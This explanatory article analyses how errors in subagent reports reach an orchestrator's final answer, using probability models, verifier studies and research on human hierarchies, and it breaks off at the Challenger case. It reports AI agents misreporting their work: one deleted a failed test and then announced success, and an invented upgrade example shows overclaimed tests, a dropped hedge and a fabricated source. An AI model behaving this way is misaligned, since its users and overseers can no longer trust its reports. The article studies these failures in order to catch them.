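# How errors in subagent reports reach an orchestrator's final answer

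## How workers' reports become an orchestrator's answer

A multi-agent system is a program in which several instances of a language model work on one task, each in its own conversation. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a web search or a command line, until it finishes or stops. In many of these systems, one instance, the *orchestrator*, divides the task, assigns the parts and writes the final answer. The others, the *subagents* or *workers*, each do one part and send back a *report*, which is usually much shorter than the record of the work. The orchestrator normally reads only these reports, and the user normally reads only the orchestrator's answer, so a worker's mistake can reach the answer without anyone else having looked at the work.

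*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Everyday teams are smaller, such as a coding assistant that sends one worker to find out how a login system works, or a research tool that sends several workers to search different parts of the web and merges what they find.

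### Why the orchestrator gets a report and not the work

One reason to delegate is that agents can work on independent parts of a task at the same time, so a team can do more thorough work than a single agent. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes thoroughness as the main benefit and warns that the whole job often takes longer. Workers can also have their own tools and instructions, which helps because an agent with twenty or more tools often has trouble choosing the right one. The reason that matters most for errors is that a model can handle only a limited amount of text.

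A model works from a *context window*, the stretch of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Long contexts cause problems well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the information in its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. This is partly due to the model's architecture, which relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. The decline is gradual, and steeper in some models than in others. Delegation avoids this by giving each worker a fresh window. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer-support agent needs a detail from an order history of more than 2,000 tokens. A worker reads the history and returns 50 to 100 tokens.

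An agent's *trace* is the full record of its run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic estimates that a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Ten traces of 50,000 tokens each would total 500,000 tokens, while ten reports of 1,500 tokens each would total 15,000. An orchestrator that read every trace would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

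Several toolkits limit how much of a worker's output the parent agent sees. *Subagents in the SDK* explains that in Anthropic's developer kit, only a worker's final message returns to the parent. AI SDK's *Subagents* describes a similar arrangement, with a setting that lets the developer summarize what the parent model sees. A LangChain forum thread, *Preventing sub agents structured output post processing in a deep agent*, points out that even validated data may not reach the parent unless it is written into the message or a file.

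According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic has also seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then get equivalent results by improving the prompt to a single agent. Its guide compares passing work between specialized agents to a game of telephone, with some detail lost at each *handoff*, the point where one agent's output becomes another's input.

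### One request from start to finish

In the first step, *assignment*, the orchestrator reads the user's request, decides how to divide it and writes a prompt for each worker. In Anthropic's kit, an ordinary worker does not receive the orchestrator's conversation or tool results. If the user mentioned a detail earlier and the orchestrator left it out of the prompt, the worker cannot take it into account. A false premise also passes to every worker whose prompt includes it.

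The worker then carries out its task in a loop, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes. At step *t* the agent picks an action based on its history so far, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. The environment returns an observation, $o_t = E(a_t)$, and both are added to the history, $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, o_t)$. By the end, the history is in effect the trace. Workers can stop too soon. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* recommends the model's lowest effort setting for fast subagents, among other uses, but notes that at lower settings the model is more likely to end its turn early, sometimes with a list of what remains.

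The worker next writes its *report*, which leaves out most of its history, so many different histories can produce the same short text. A worker that ran every test and a worker that ran none can both write that all tests pass, and the orchestrator can't tell from that sentence alone which worker ran them. Kim and colleagues use the term "coordination tax" for the general problem that a team has to compress its history into messages, while a single agent keeps its whole history in one place.

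In *synthesis*, the orchestrator compares the reports, resolves conflicts between them and decides whether it has enough information. It may send out more workers after reading the early reports, as the orchestrators do in Deng, Huang and colleagues' *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026). Finally, it writes the *answer*, and may summarize the reports again as it does so. Some systems add more levels of workers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, workers can start other workers, down to five levels below the main conversation, and only the top-level worker's summary returns to the main conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

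### What can go wrong in a report

The most obvious failure is *fabrication*, where a worker reports a finding, source or action that has no basis in the trace. For example, it might cite an article that it never opened or that doesn't exist.

An *overclaim* exaggerates real work, crediting the worker with more than the trace shows. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case from actual use in which an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the integration tests were converted. A related error is the *omission*, a report that leaves out a gap or failure without denying it. If a worker reads half the files and lists the three bugs it found without mentioning that it skipped the rest, every sentence may be true, but the reader will assume the other files have no bugs.

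The remaining failure is the loss of a *hedge*, meaning wording that marks a finding as uncertain, partial or conditional. For example, "One user reported that it worked" becomes "it works". This is easy to do by accident, because the job is to shorten a text and qualifications look like something the reader can do without. The orchestrator can also drop a hedge that the worker kept.

These categories overlap. If a worker runs 30 tests but reports running 200, a researcher could call the report an overclaim or call the other 170 tests fabricated. Researchers classify such cases differently, so their counts are not always comparable.

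### An invented example: is the upgrade safe?

The following case and the software in it are invented. A user maintains a program that depends on a library called Tarnbox and asks an AI system whether it is safe to upgrade from version 3 to version 4. The orchestrator sends out three workers.

| Assignment | What the trace contains | What the worker reports |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Run the project's tests on version 4 | 31 tests ran and passed. The other 181 needed a database that the worker could not start. | "Ran the full test suite on version 4. All 212 tests pass." |
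| Find out whether version 4 opens files saved by version 3 | One forum post, whose writer had opened "a couple of small files" without trouble | "Yes, version 4 reads version 3 files." |
| Check the official documentation for breaking changes | Three searches, none of which turned up a page about version 4 | "The official migration guide lists no breaking changes," with the web address of a page that does not exist |

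The orchestrator reads three short, clear reports that all point the same way, and writes:

> Yes, you can safely upgrade to Tarnbox 4. All 212 of your tests pass on the new version, it reads your existing files, and the official migration guide lists no breaking changes.

The test worker overclaimed and omitted the database failure, the forum worker dropped a hedge, and the documentation worker fabricated a source. The orchestrator invented no facts. Each clause of its second sentence repeats a report faithfully, but it added the word "safely" and the impression that three separate checks agreed. The traces show only that 31 of 212 tests pass, that one stranger had no trouble with a couple of small files, and that the searches turned up no official guidance. A user who read that would probably not upgrade a live system the same afternoon.

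The forum worker's flat "yes" is also a failure of *calibration*, the match between how confident a worker's statements are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated worker marks a hundred findings as 90 percent certain, about ninety of them are correct. If the forum worker had written "perhaps, on the word of one user", the orchestrator could have given the finding less weight or looked further. When every report sounds equally confident, the orchestrator can't use tone to judge which findings are reliable.

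Agreement among the reports deserves suspicion too. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that workers tend to make together because they share a model, a source or a premise. If the orchestrator had asked each worker to "confirm that the upgrade is safe", all three would have started from the same slanted premise, and their agreement would have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Sharing a model can have a similar effect. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. If three copies of one model read the same forum post, their opinions about Tarnbox would not be independent.

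*Error amplification* is the error of a multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent on the same measure. If a single agent gets 10 percent of questions wrong and a team gets 15 percent wrong, the factor is 1.5. A factor below 1 means that the team removes more errors than it adds.

### Where something could stop a false claim

The earliest chance to catch an error is when the worker writes its report. The orchestrator's instructions could require the exact test command and its output, or a list of everything left undone. This would make it an *evidence-carrying report*, one whose claims come with material the receiver can check, such as quotations, logs or proofs. A pasted test log would have shown 31 results where the report claimed 212. The strictest version is possible in mathematics. In the Fermat project that Martin describes, the agents had to submit their proofs in Lean, a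 language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked each submission, so nobody had to rely on an agent's claim that a proof was finished. The safety of an upgrade can't be proved in this way.

The next chance to catch an error comes at the handoff, when ordinary software carries the report from worker to orchestrator. That software could open every cited address, or compare the number of tests in the report with the number in the trace. It would need each claim's *provenance*, the record of where the claim came from and what happened to it on the way. Claude Code already stores much of the raw material for this record, since it saves each worker's trace in a separate file and keeps it for 30 days by default. It also scans reports automatically, but Anthropic explains that this scan looks for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, in case a web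 page has planted instructions for the main agent. The scan does not test whether the findings are true, so all three Tarnbox reports would pass.

Handoff software catches some cruder failures. Since version 2.1.199, Claude Code has reported a worker's crash on a server error or usage limit as a failure. Earlier versions could return the error text as if it were the worker's findings. According to Anthropic, version 2.1.211 fixed an orchestrator error in which Claude sometimes reported results for a background worker that had not finished. The user could therefore receive a false finding that no worker had reported.

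The last chance to catch an error comes when the orchestrator decides whether to accept the report. It could open the supposed migration guide, rerun the tests, or go back to the worker, which in Claude Code can resume with its full history. Anthropic observes that more capable orchestrators can increasingly evaluate their workers' output directly. The orchestrator could also use a *verifier*, a person, model or program that checks a result before anyone uses it. A verifier's *catch rate* is the share of real errors that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct results that it wrongly flags. Given 20 bad reports and 80 good ones, a verifier that flags 15 of the bad and 8 of the good has a catch rate of 75 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Both rates matter, because a verifier that flags everything catches every error but is useless. If the verifier is a model,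 its verdict is another report that could be wrong. The most significant failure that Anthropic describes in such verifiers is declaring success after running only one or two tests that pass, which is roughly what the Tarnbox test worker did.

The evidence on how often such errors reach users, and on what reduces them, is very uneven. Probability models can show how small error rates build up over several levels, but only under assumptions that real agents may not meet. Studies of human organizations suggest why reports become more optimistic as they move up, but give no rates for AI. Taxonomies drawn from traces are better at showing which failures exist than how common they are. Records of deployed agents and developers' disclosures, including one that a frontier model relays its subagents' claims without verifying them, come from real use but don't isolate causes well. Controlled experiments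 can isolate causes by comparing reports with traces, following caveats through handoffs or planting errors, though usually on tasks tidier than real ones. The most practical evidence comes from trials of remedies, in which researchers change what a report must contain, who checks it or how the orchestrator weighs it against others, and then count the errors that remain.

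## Probability models of errors moving up a hierarchy

The simplest models give every subagent the same chance of error and calculate how often at least one error reaches the final answer. They count a report as wrong if it contains at least one false claim that matters, and as right otherwise. Most also assume that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Real agents often violate this assumption, but it keeps the arithmetic easy and gives a baseline to compare them with.

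### Longer chains and wider teams

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps in a row, and each step needs the previous one to be right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives a typical example in which ten steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time all succeed only about 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a chain of 100 steps, which succeeds 37 percent of the time when each step succeeds 99 percent of the time.

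Orchestrators often run workers in parallel, and much the same reasoning applies, because the answer is free of errors only if every report behind it is. If each worker's report has probability $e = 1 - p$ of being false, the chance that at least one of $n$ reports is false is $1 - (1 - e)^n$. With 20 workers and a 5 percent error rate for each, at least one report is false in 64 percent of runs.

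Suppose the orchestrator catches errors at rate $c$ and removes every one it catches. Each worker then passes on an error with probability $e(1 - c)$, and the chance that at least one error gets through is $1 - (1 - e(1 - c))^n$. With a catch rate of 60 percent, this chance falls from 64 percent to 33 percent. The consequences may be milder than in a chain, where a wrong step can spoil everything after it, because one false finding out of twenty may spoil only a paragraph.

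These formulas also assume that a step's risk doesn't depend on where it comes in the run. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a single agent reads the task and everything it has produced at every step, so its context keeps growing, and the chance of failure depends on the size of that context. Splitting the run between several agents gives each a shorter context, but each handoff uses tokens to write a summary, which the next agent has to read. A team can therefore do better than one agent if long contexts cause enough errors and the summaries take few tokens. The measured error curves didn't follow the paper's simple formulas over their whole range, so the formulas hold only close to the conditions they were fitted to.

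### Adding levels of managers

In a larger system, managers may sit between the workers and the orchestrator. Each manager reads $b$ reports, and each report carries an error past the manager with probability $e(1 - c)$. All $b$ come through clean with probability $(1 - e(1 - c))^b$. The manager also has to avoid adding a mistake of its own while writing, which it does with probability $1 - s$, where $s$ is its own error rate. The error rate one level up is therefore

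$$e_{\text{next}} = 1 - (1 - s)\,(1 - e(1 - c))^b$$

For each further level, $e_{\text{next}}$ takes the place of $e$.

In one example, 16 workers report to four managers, who report to one orchestrator. The workers err 5 percent of the time, and the managers and the orchestrator each add their own error 2 percent of the time. If the managers and the orchestrator catch no errors from below, the managers' reports are wrong 20 percent of the time and the final answer is wrong 60 percent of the time. If they each catch 60 percent of the errors that reach them, those figures fall to 10 percent and 16 percent.

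The table shows how the 16 percent responds when one number changes at a time.

| Change | Final answer wrong |
| :- | :- |
| No change | 16 percent |
| Managers and orchestrator add half as many errors ($s = 0.01$) | 14 percent |
| Workers make half as many errors ($e = 0.025$) | 11 percent |
| Half as many errors slip past each reader ($c = 0.8$) | 7 percent |
| All 16 workers report straight to the orchestrator | 29 percent |

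Catching errors more reliably helps most because errors are checked for twice, first by the managers and then by the orchestrator. Removing the managers makes results worse because it removes the first check. In this model, managers help only if they check the work they pass on. If nobody catches errors, the answer is wrong 60 percent of the time with managers and 57 percent without them.

When error rates are small, the formula simplifies to $e_{\text{next}} \approx s + b(1 - c)e$, so each level multiplies the errors below it by about $b(1 - c)$. With four workers per manager, this factor exceeds 1 when the catch rate is below 75 percent. Errors then grow with every level, much as in the economist Oliver Williamson's model of how firms lose control as they add layers. At a catch rate of 60 percent, a third level would raise the final error rate from 16 to 25 percent, and five levels, the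 depth that Claude Code permits, would raise it to 47 percent. At a catch rate of 90 percent, the two-level team's final answer would be wrong 3.5 percent of the time, less often than a single worker's report.

The model assumes that the orchestrator catches 60 percent of the errors the managers missed. That rate is probably too high, because those errors may have got past the managers by being hard to spot.

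### A bound on error amplification

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) states a theorem that bounds error amplification at a single level. Suppose $n$ workers do separate subtasks, each with error rate $e$, and let the amplification $A$ be the team's failure rate divided by $e$. In an independent team, a combiner merges the results without checking them, and $A \le n$. In a centralized team, a hub reads all the results and catches a share $c$ of the errors, and $A \le n(1 - c)$.

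The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one event can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. With $n$ workers, that sum is $ne$ without checking and $ne(1 - c)$ with it, and dividing by $e$ gives the bounds $n$ and $n(1 - c)$. The exact values are lower. In Banu's example, three coding workers each err 10 percent of the time, so without checking the team fails 27.1 percent of the time and $A = 2.71$. A reviewer who catches half the errors lowers $A$ to about 1.43. For the team of 20 workers with a 5 percent error rate, $A$ is 12.8 without checking, against a bound of 20. With a 60 percent catch rate, $A$ is 6.6, against a bound of 8.

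Banu assumes that errors are independent across subtasks, that one surviving error spoils the result, and that the hub's catch rate is about the same for every subtask. The formula also assumes that the hub removes every error it catches and adds none of its own. The catch rate doesn't show how hard some errors are to detect. Banu's hub finds errors by comparing the reports with each other and with the original task, so it is unlikely to catch a false claim that fits everything else, like those about Tarnbox. Banu also uses the data processing inequality, a standard result from information theory, which implies that further reasoning about a summary can't help a receiver recover what the summary left out.

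The theorem also compares jobs of different sizes, since its baseline is one agent doing one subtask, while the team does $n$. If a single agent did all $n$ subtasks with the same error rate, it would fail as often as the unchecked team, and the amplification would be 1. The bound of $n$ therefore reflects the risk of a bigger job and does not show that dividing the job among workers makes errors more likely.

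Banu warns against treating measured amplification factors as estimates of $n$ or $c$. Kim and colleagues report factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized teams, but these measure extra work caused by failed coordination. The ratio of task error rates is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

### When checking does harm

In the models so far, an error disappears once someone catches it. In practice somebody has to repair it, and a verifier can also raise a false alarm about correct work. Dastidar gives a formula for this. Let $c$ again be the catch rate and $r$ the repair rate, the share of caught errors that the system fixes. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate and $h$ the breakage rate, the share of false alarms that end with correct work being damaged. (Dastidar writes $b$ for the breakage rate.) If a step is right with probability $p$ before the check, then afterwards it is right with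 probability

$$p' = p(1 - fh) + (1 - p)cr$$

The first term covers work that was right and stays right. It goes wrong only if the verifier flags it and the attempted repair breaks it. The second term covers work that was wrong and that the check puts right. Checking helps if $p'$ is greater than $p$, which happens when $(1 - p)cr > pfh$. In other words, it must repair more bad work than it breaks good work. Solving for $h$ gives the most breakage that the loop can afford:

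$$h < \frac{(1 - p)\,cr}{pf}$$

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well ten agents checked their own command-line work. The agents caught 61 percent of wrong solutions, repaired 49 percent of those they caught, and passed about 90 percent of correct solutions, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent. At these rates, if a worker is right 95 percent of the time, checking lowers accuracy when $h$, the share of false alarms that damage correct work, exceeds $(0.05 \times 0.61 \times 0.49)/(0.95 \times 0.10)$, or about 0.16.

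Without checks, a chain of ten steps succeeds 60 percent of the time. Checks raise this to 70 percent if their false alarms never do damage, but lower it to 42 percent if half the false alarms do damage.

The limit gets stricter as workers improve, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct results to break. At 99 percent accuracy, the same verifier helps only if fewer than about 3 percent of its false alarms do damage. Below about 75 percent accuracy, it can't do net harm, even if every false alarm breaks a correct result. A verifier that helped with a weak model could therefore do net harm after an upgrade. This assumes that the verifier's rates stay the same, which they may not, since a better worker's remaining errors are probably harder to catch.

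Low repair rates also let more errors through the hierarchy. If the managers and the orchestrator caught and repaired errors at the rates in Luo and colleagues' study, they would eliminate about 30 percent of them ($0.61 \times 0.49$). The 16-worker team's final answer would be wrong 37 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when they removed 60 percent of errors. The orchestrator could discard a suspicious report instead of repairing it, but the answer would then lack that finding.

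A false alarm that stops the whole job is the extreme case, with $h = 1$. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a program that checks each handoff against written rules and halts the workflow when it finds a violation. Manual review found that 35 of its 94 halts were false alarms. When those false alarms were counted as failures, the checked workflows scored below the unchecked ones in four of six settings. The paper's first version had reported gains in all six, partly because three of its scoring programs gave full credit for any early halt.

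### How far to trust an accepted report

An orchestrator that receives a report marked "checked" needs to know how likely it is to be false anyway. Suppose 10 of every 100 reports are false, and the verifier accepts 40 percent of the false ones and rejects 10 percent of the true ones. It accepts 4 false reports and 81 true ones, so 4 of the 85 accepted reports are false, or about 4.7 percent. In symbols, the chance $q$ that an accepted report is false is

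$$q = \frac{e(1 - c)}{e(1 - c) + (1 - e)(1 - f)}$$

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a system that discards rejected results and retries until the verifier accepts one. If an answer needs $n$ accepted results, and each is false with probability $q$, then at least one is false with probability $1 - (1 - q)^n$. With 20 accepted reports and $q$ at 4.7 percent, that probability is 62 percent, compared with 88 percent without any check.

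The share of accepted reports that are false depends heavily on how many reports were false to begin with. If half were false, the same verifier would leave 31 percent of accepted reports false. In Luo and colleagues' agents, checks passed about 90 percent of correct solutions, but only 51.5 percent of the solutions that passed were correct. Their rates imply that only about three in ten of the first solutions were correct, so the modest share of wrong solutions that the checks missed made up nearly half of those that passed.

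If a report must pass several independent checks, each one multiplies the odds that an accepted report is false by $(1 - c)/(1 - f)$, which is 4/9 in this example. A second check lowers $q$ from 4.7 to 2.1 percent, and a third lowers it to 1.0 percent. Each extra check also rejects some true reports, so the system has to do more work. With three checks, it needs on average 1.5 attempts and 4.5 checks to get one accepted report.

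These gains require the checks to be independent. A model that accepts a plausible invented citation once will probably accept it again, so a second check would use more compute but add little. Zhao and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent checks, but applying that version requires measuring how often a false report passes all of them.

### Errors that coincide

Two models can seem to err independently and still make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unknown quantities. Within a run, the answers to a question scattered around their average almost independently, with correlations between -0.01 and 0.03. But the average was often wrong, and different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Their average errors correlated at 0.83,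 or at 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme questions. Averaging repeated answers would therefore reduce the scatter but not the shared error.

Other tests also found shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time in one set of test results and 60 percent in another. It also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

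In all of these tests, every model answered the same question. An orchestrator's workers usually do different parts of a task, so the results apply most directly to duplicate workers and to verifiers that judge another model's work. Workers on different parts can still share a source or a premise.

In a simple model from Patel and colleagues, all the workers are right or wrong together with probability $\rho$, and otherwise they err independently. For the team of 20 workers with a 5 percent error rate, setting $\rho = 0.5$ lowers the chance of at least one false report to 35 percent, from 64 percent when errors are fully independent. The average number of false reports per run is still one, because in 2.5 percent of runs all 20 workers are wrong together, which would almost never happen if they were independent. An orchestrator that looks for conflicts between reports is least likely to find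 any in those runs.

The same formula undermines Patel and colleagues' case for having many models vote. If 13 models err independently, each 5 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in about one vote in a million. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. At that value, the formula gives an error rate of 0.4 percent, more than a thousand times the paper's target of 3.4 errors per million. Yet the paper concludes that voting could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, at which the formula gives an error rate of almost 5 percent, hardly better than a single model's.

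### Errors that build on earlier errors

Independence also fails along a chain, because later agents use what earlier ones produced. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a false assumption can stay in memory, where another agent can reuse it. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives the example of an agent putting a transaction in the wrong category, which can affect decisions about which country's rules apply, the tax rate and whether there is an exemption. The paper treats the product of the step success rates only as a reference point, and Elina likewise considers $p^n$ useful only as intuition.

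Dependence between steps can make error-free runs more common than $p^n$ predicts. Suppose a step fails 5 percent of the time after a good step and 25 percent of the time after a bad one. The average failure rate settles at about 6.3 percent, and using that average in $p^n$ gives 52 percent of ten-step runs free of errors. The true figure is 59 percent, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

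*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests instead that the chance of an error-free run falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, because agents have limited ability to notice and undo early errors. This explanation is incomplete. $p^n$ is already the chance that no error occurs, so a lack of recovery can't lower it. The error rate would also have to rise during the run, perhaps because the context gets longer.

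### Predictions compared with real runs

The chain formula can work well on a uniform task. Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, after measuring an error rate of 4.9 percent per step on separate data. They predicted that 45 percent of chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did, a difference well within chance. They also used their theory to choose how often to check the work, and arrived at every four steps. In a trial on new chains, this policy used the fewest resources of those that met their reliability target, with one failure in 100. The check was a program that could calculate the right result, which few orchestrators have. Even on this simple task, error rates varied sharply between points in the chain.

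On a more varied task, the formula greatly underestimated success. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs in simulated web services, some of them chains of up to 20 subtasks. The models passed 93 percent of individual subtasks. Multiplying the relevant success rates predicted that they would pass 41 percent of the 20-subtask chains, but they passed 74 percent, excluding chains that no model could complete. One reason is that the graders checked only the final result and the earlier subtasks it depended on, so an agent could skip or fail some of the others and still pass. Another is that success is correlated too, since a model that can do one subtask in a chain can often do the rest. In 77 percent of failed runs, the model brought the simulated system to the correct final state and went wrong only in the answer it returned. A probability model that assigns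 errors only to the steps of the work would miss those failures.

Some limits hold regardless of how the errors depend on each other. If 20 workers each err 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false report is between 5 percent, if they always err together, and 100 percent, if exactly one errs in every run. If the errors are independent, it is 64 percent. If the orchestrator removes 60 percent of each worker's errors, the range becomes 2 to 40 percent. The models are therefore a reasonable guide to which changes should help and which numbers matter most, but measuring a team's actual error rate requires counting errors in its runs.

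## Studies of distorted reporting in human organizations

Long before language models existed, managers relied on summaries of work they hadn't seen. Economists and psychologists have studied how those summaries go wrong. Their simplest model closely resembles the chain formula $p^n$. They also asked why a report changes as it moves up an organization, which a probability model can't explain.

### How control leaks away between levels

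Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, set out to explain why firms don't grow forever. He argued that some control is lost at every level. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually fulfills. If $\alpha$ is the same throughout a firm with $n$ levels, the fraction of the top manager's intentions that survives to the bottom is

$$A = \alpha^{n-1}$$

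The exponent is $n-1$ because $n$ levels have $n-1$ handoffs between them. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a firm with five levels keeps 66 percent, so about a third of the work at the bottom does nothing for the goals of the person at the top. In the chain formula, 66 percent would instead be the chance that every step went right.

Williamson gave two reasons for the loss, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote both at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. One is retelling. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings from one to the next, and found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. In one series of 18 drawings, each copied from the one before, an owl turned into a cat. Bartlett's participants could still believe they had passed on everything important.

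The other reason is limited attention. When a firm adds a level, a top manager who was already busy has to give up detail about the old parts of the firm to learn about the new ones. Neither reason requires anyone to lie or shirk, and Williamson expected some loss even when subordinates fully shared their superiors' goals.

An invented firm shows how this limits growth. Each manager supervises ten people and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them. If all of a worker's effort is useful, the worker produces goods worth twice their wage, after other costs. With $\alpha = 0.9$, profit in Williamson's model peaks at five levels, with 10,000 workers at the bottom. A sixth level cuts profit by two-thirds and a seventh turns it into a loss, because each new level multiplies the wage bill by about ten and useful output by only nine. The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. At 0.95, the most profitable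 size is 11 levels and ten billion workers, more than the world's population. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why a limit might exist than for calculating it.

A firm can have fewer levels if each manager supervises more people. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, a firm with 100 workers needs three levels if each manager supervises ten people and four if each supervises five. Managers in the taller firm have more time for each subordinate, but reports go through an extra handoff, so they may be more or less accurate overall. In Williamson's model, managers never restore what was lost at an earlier level, whereas managers in the previous section's hierarchy model could catch errors.

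Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied that the limit depends on how managers supervise. Loss of control may limit the firm's size if employees can tell when they are being monitored. The height of the hierarchy imposes no limit if they can't tell, presumably because employees then have to work properly all the time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this reply, which they think needs implausible extra assumptions, and they cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. The two sides also seem to be discussing different losses. Surprise checks can deter shirking, but they don't stop an honest subordinate from misunderstanding an instruction.

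Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn then added time to the model. Their simulation follows one boss and one honest, obedient worker through 100 decision periods. The boss gives orders and asks for information, the worker answers, and random noise garbles a little of each message. The boss uses earlier answers to choose the next questions, so a slightly false picture leads to slightly worse questions. In eight of the ten runs they report, control stayed high for a while and then collapsed suddenly and permanently. The other two collapsed when the simulation ran for longer. They conclude that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable.

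That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed relationship between the quality of the boss's questions and the quality of the worker's answers. In an earlier version of the simulation, the two were proportional, and control varied without collapsing. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn considered this unrealistic, arguing that people distort material more when it makes less sense to them, so they raised the relationship to the power of 1.2. The collapses appeared only after this change. The researchers acknowledge that the model proves nothing and offer it as support for a conjecture.

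### Why people hold back bad news

Studies of people suggest that motives, as well as noise, distort reports. Athanassiades (1973) and Roberts and O'Reilly (1974) found that distortion depended partly on personality, including ambition, security and trust, and partly on structure, such as the degree of authority. People were especially reluctant to give their superiors bad news, according to a summary in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015). In a later survey of 40 employees, hierarchy came up as a reason for silence in 20 percent of cases, but such a survey can't separate the effect of hierarchy from other causes.

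Reitzig and Maciejovsky tested two opposite predictions about how many proposals middle managers forward to their superiors. A 1986 model by the economists Sah and Stiglitz implies that managers should forward more when they have more superiors, since someone above can still reject the bad ones. Organizational psychologists expected them to forward fewer, because they fear criticism or feel they have no control over what happens next.

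The field study used data from a consumer goods company that in 2006 began inviting its roughly 50,000 employees to submit ideas. A local middle manager screened each idea and could reject it, keep it for the local business, send it to superiors as relevant to the whole company, or both keep it and send it up. Nobody rechecked the rejected ideas. The analysis covered 9,765 ideas and adjusted for the size of the unit, the type and length of the idea, and the people involved. Managers in units with steeper hierarchies sent fewer ideas upward. Reitzig and Maciejovsky estimate that one more manager at a unit's second-highest level would mean about 10 percent fewer ideas from below. Hierarchy had no visible effect on how often the same managers kept ideas for local use, a decision that they and their peers made.

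This evidence is weaker than the number of ideas suggests, because the sample covered only three business units and everyone in a unit had the same hierarchy score. Some other difference between the units could therefore explain the result.

In a more controlled test, Reitzig and Maciejovsky had 60 students play a middle manager with one or two simulated superiors. In each round, the students saw ten ideas, five of them good, and could learn the exact quality of up to six. They shared in the organization's profit, which fell whenever the organization lost a good idea or adopted a bad one. After 20 rounds, some students began to pay a penalty for each bad idea they passed to a superior, to represent fear of criticism. Others began to pay a smaller charge for every idea they passed on, good or bad, to represent the trouble of dealing with their superiors' questions.

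When students had to pay the charge, adding a second superior reduced the number of ideas they passed up by about two per round, compared with only about a tenth of an idea under the penalty. With neither the charge nor the penalty, a second superior made no clear difference.

Reitzig and Maciejovsky set the payments so that students facing either cost would earn more by passing fewer ideas upward when they had two superiors. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to what reporting costs them, but not how large those costs are in a real office. It also measured only whether students withheld ideas, since they had no way to describe a bad idea as good.

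Some kinds of information may survive a hierarchy better than others. Ouchi's survey of 215 departments, based on 2,363 questionnaires, compared behavior control, where managers watch how people work, with output control, where they measure results. Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Behavior control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions.

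The survey was about how managers control their staff, so it doesn't show that workers should report numbers. Figures can also be false even when a measure is used consistently. "All 212 tests pass" is a measure of output, and in the Tarnbox example it was already false when the worker wrote it.

### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that engineers had argued against launching in the cold and that the officials who approved the launch didn't know about their objections.

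The engineers' warning changed as it moved up the launch decision chain. The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, and Thiokol dealt with project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Above those managers were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters.

| Time | Who told whom | What the message was |
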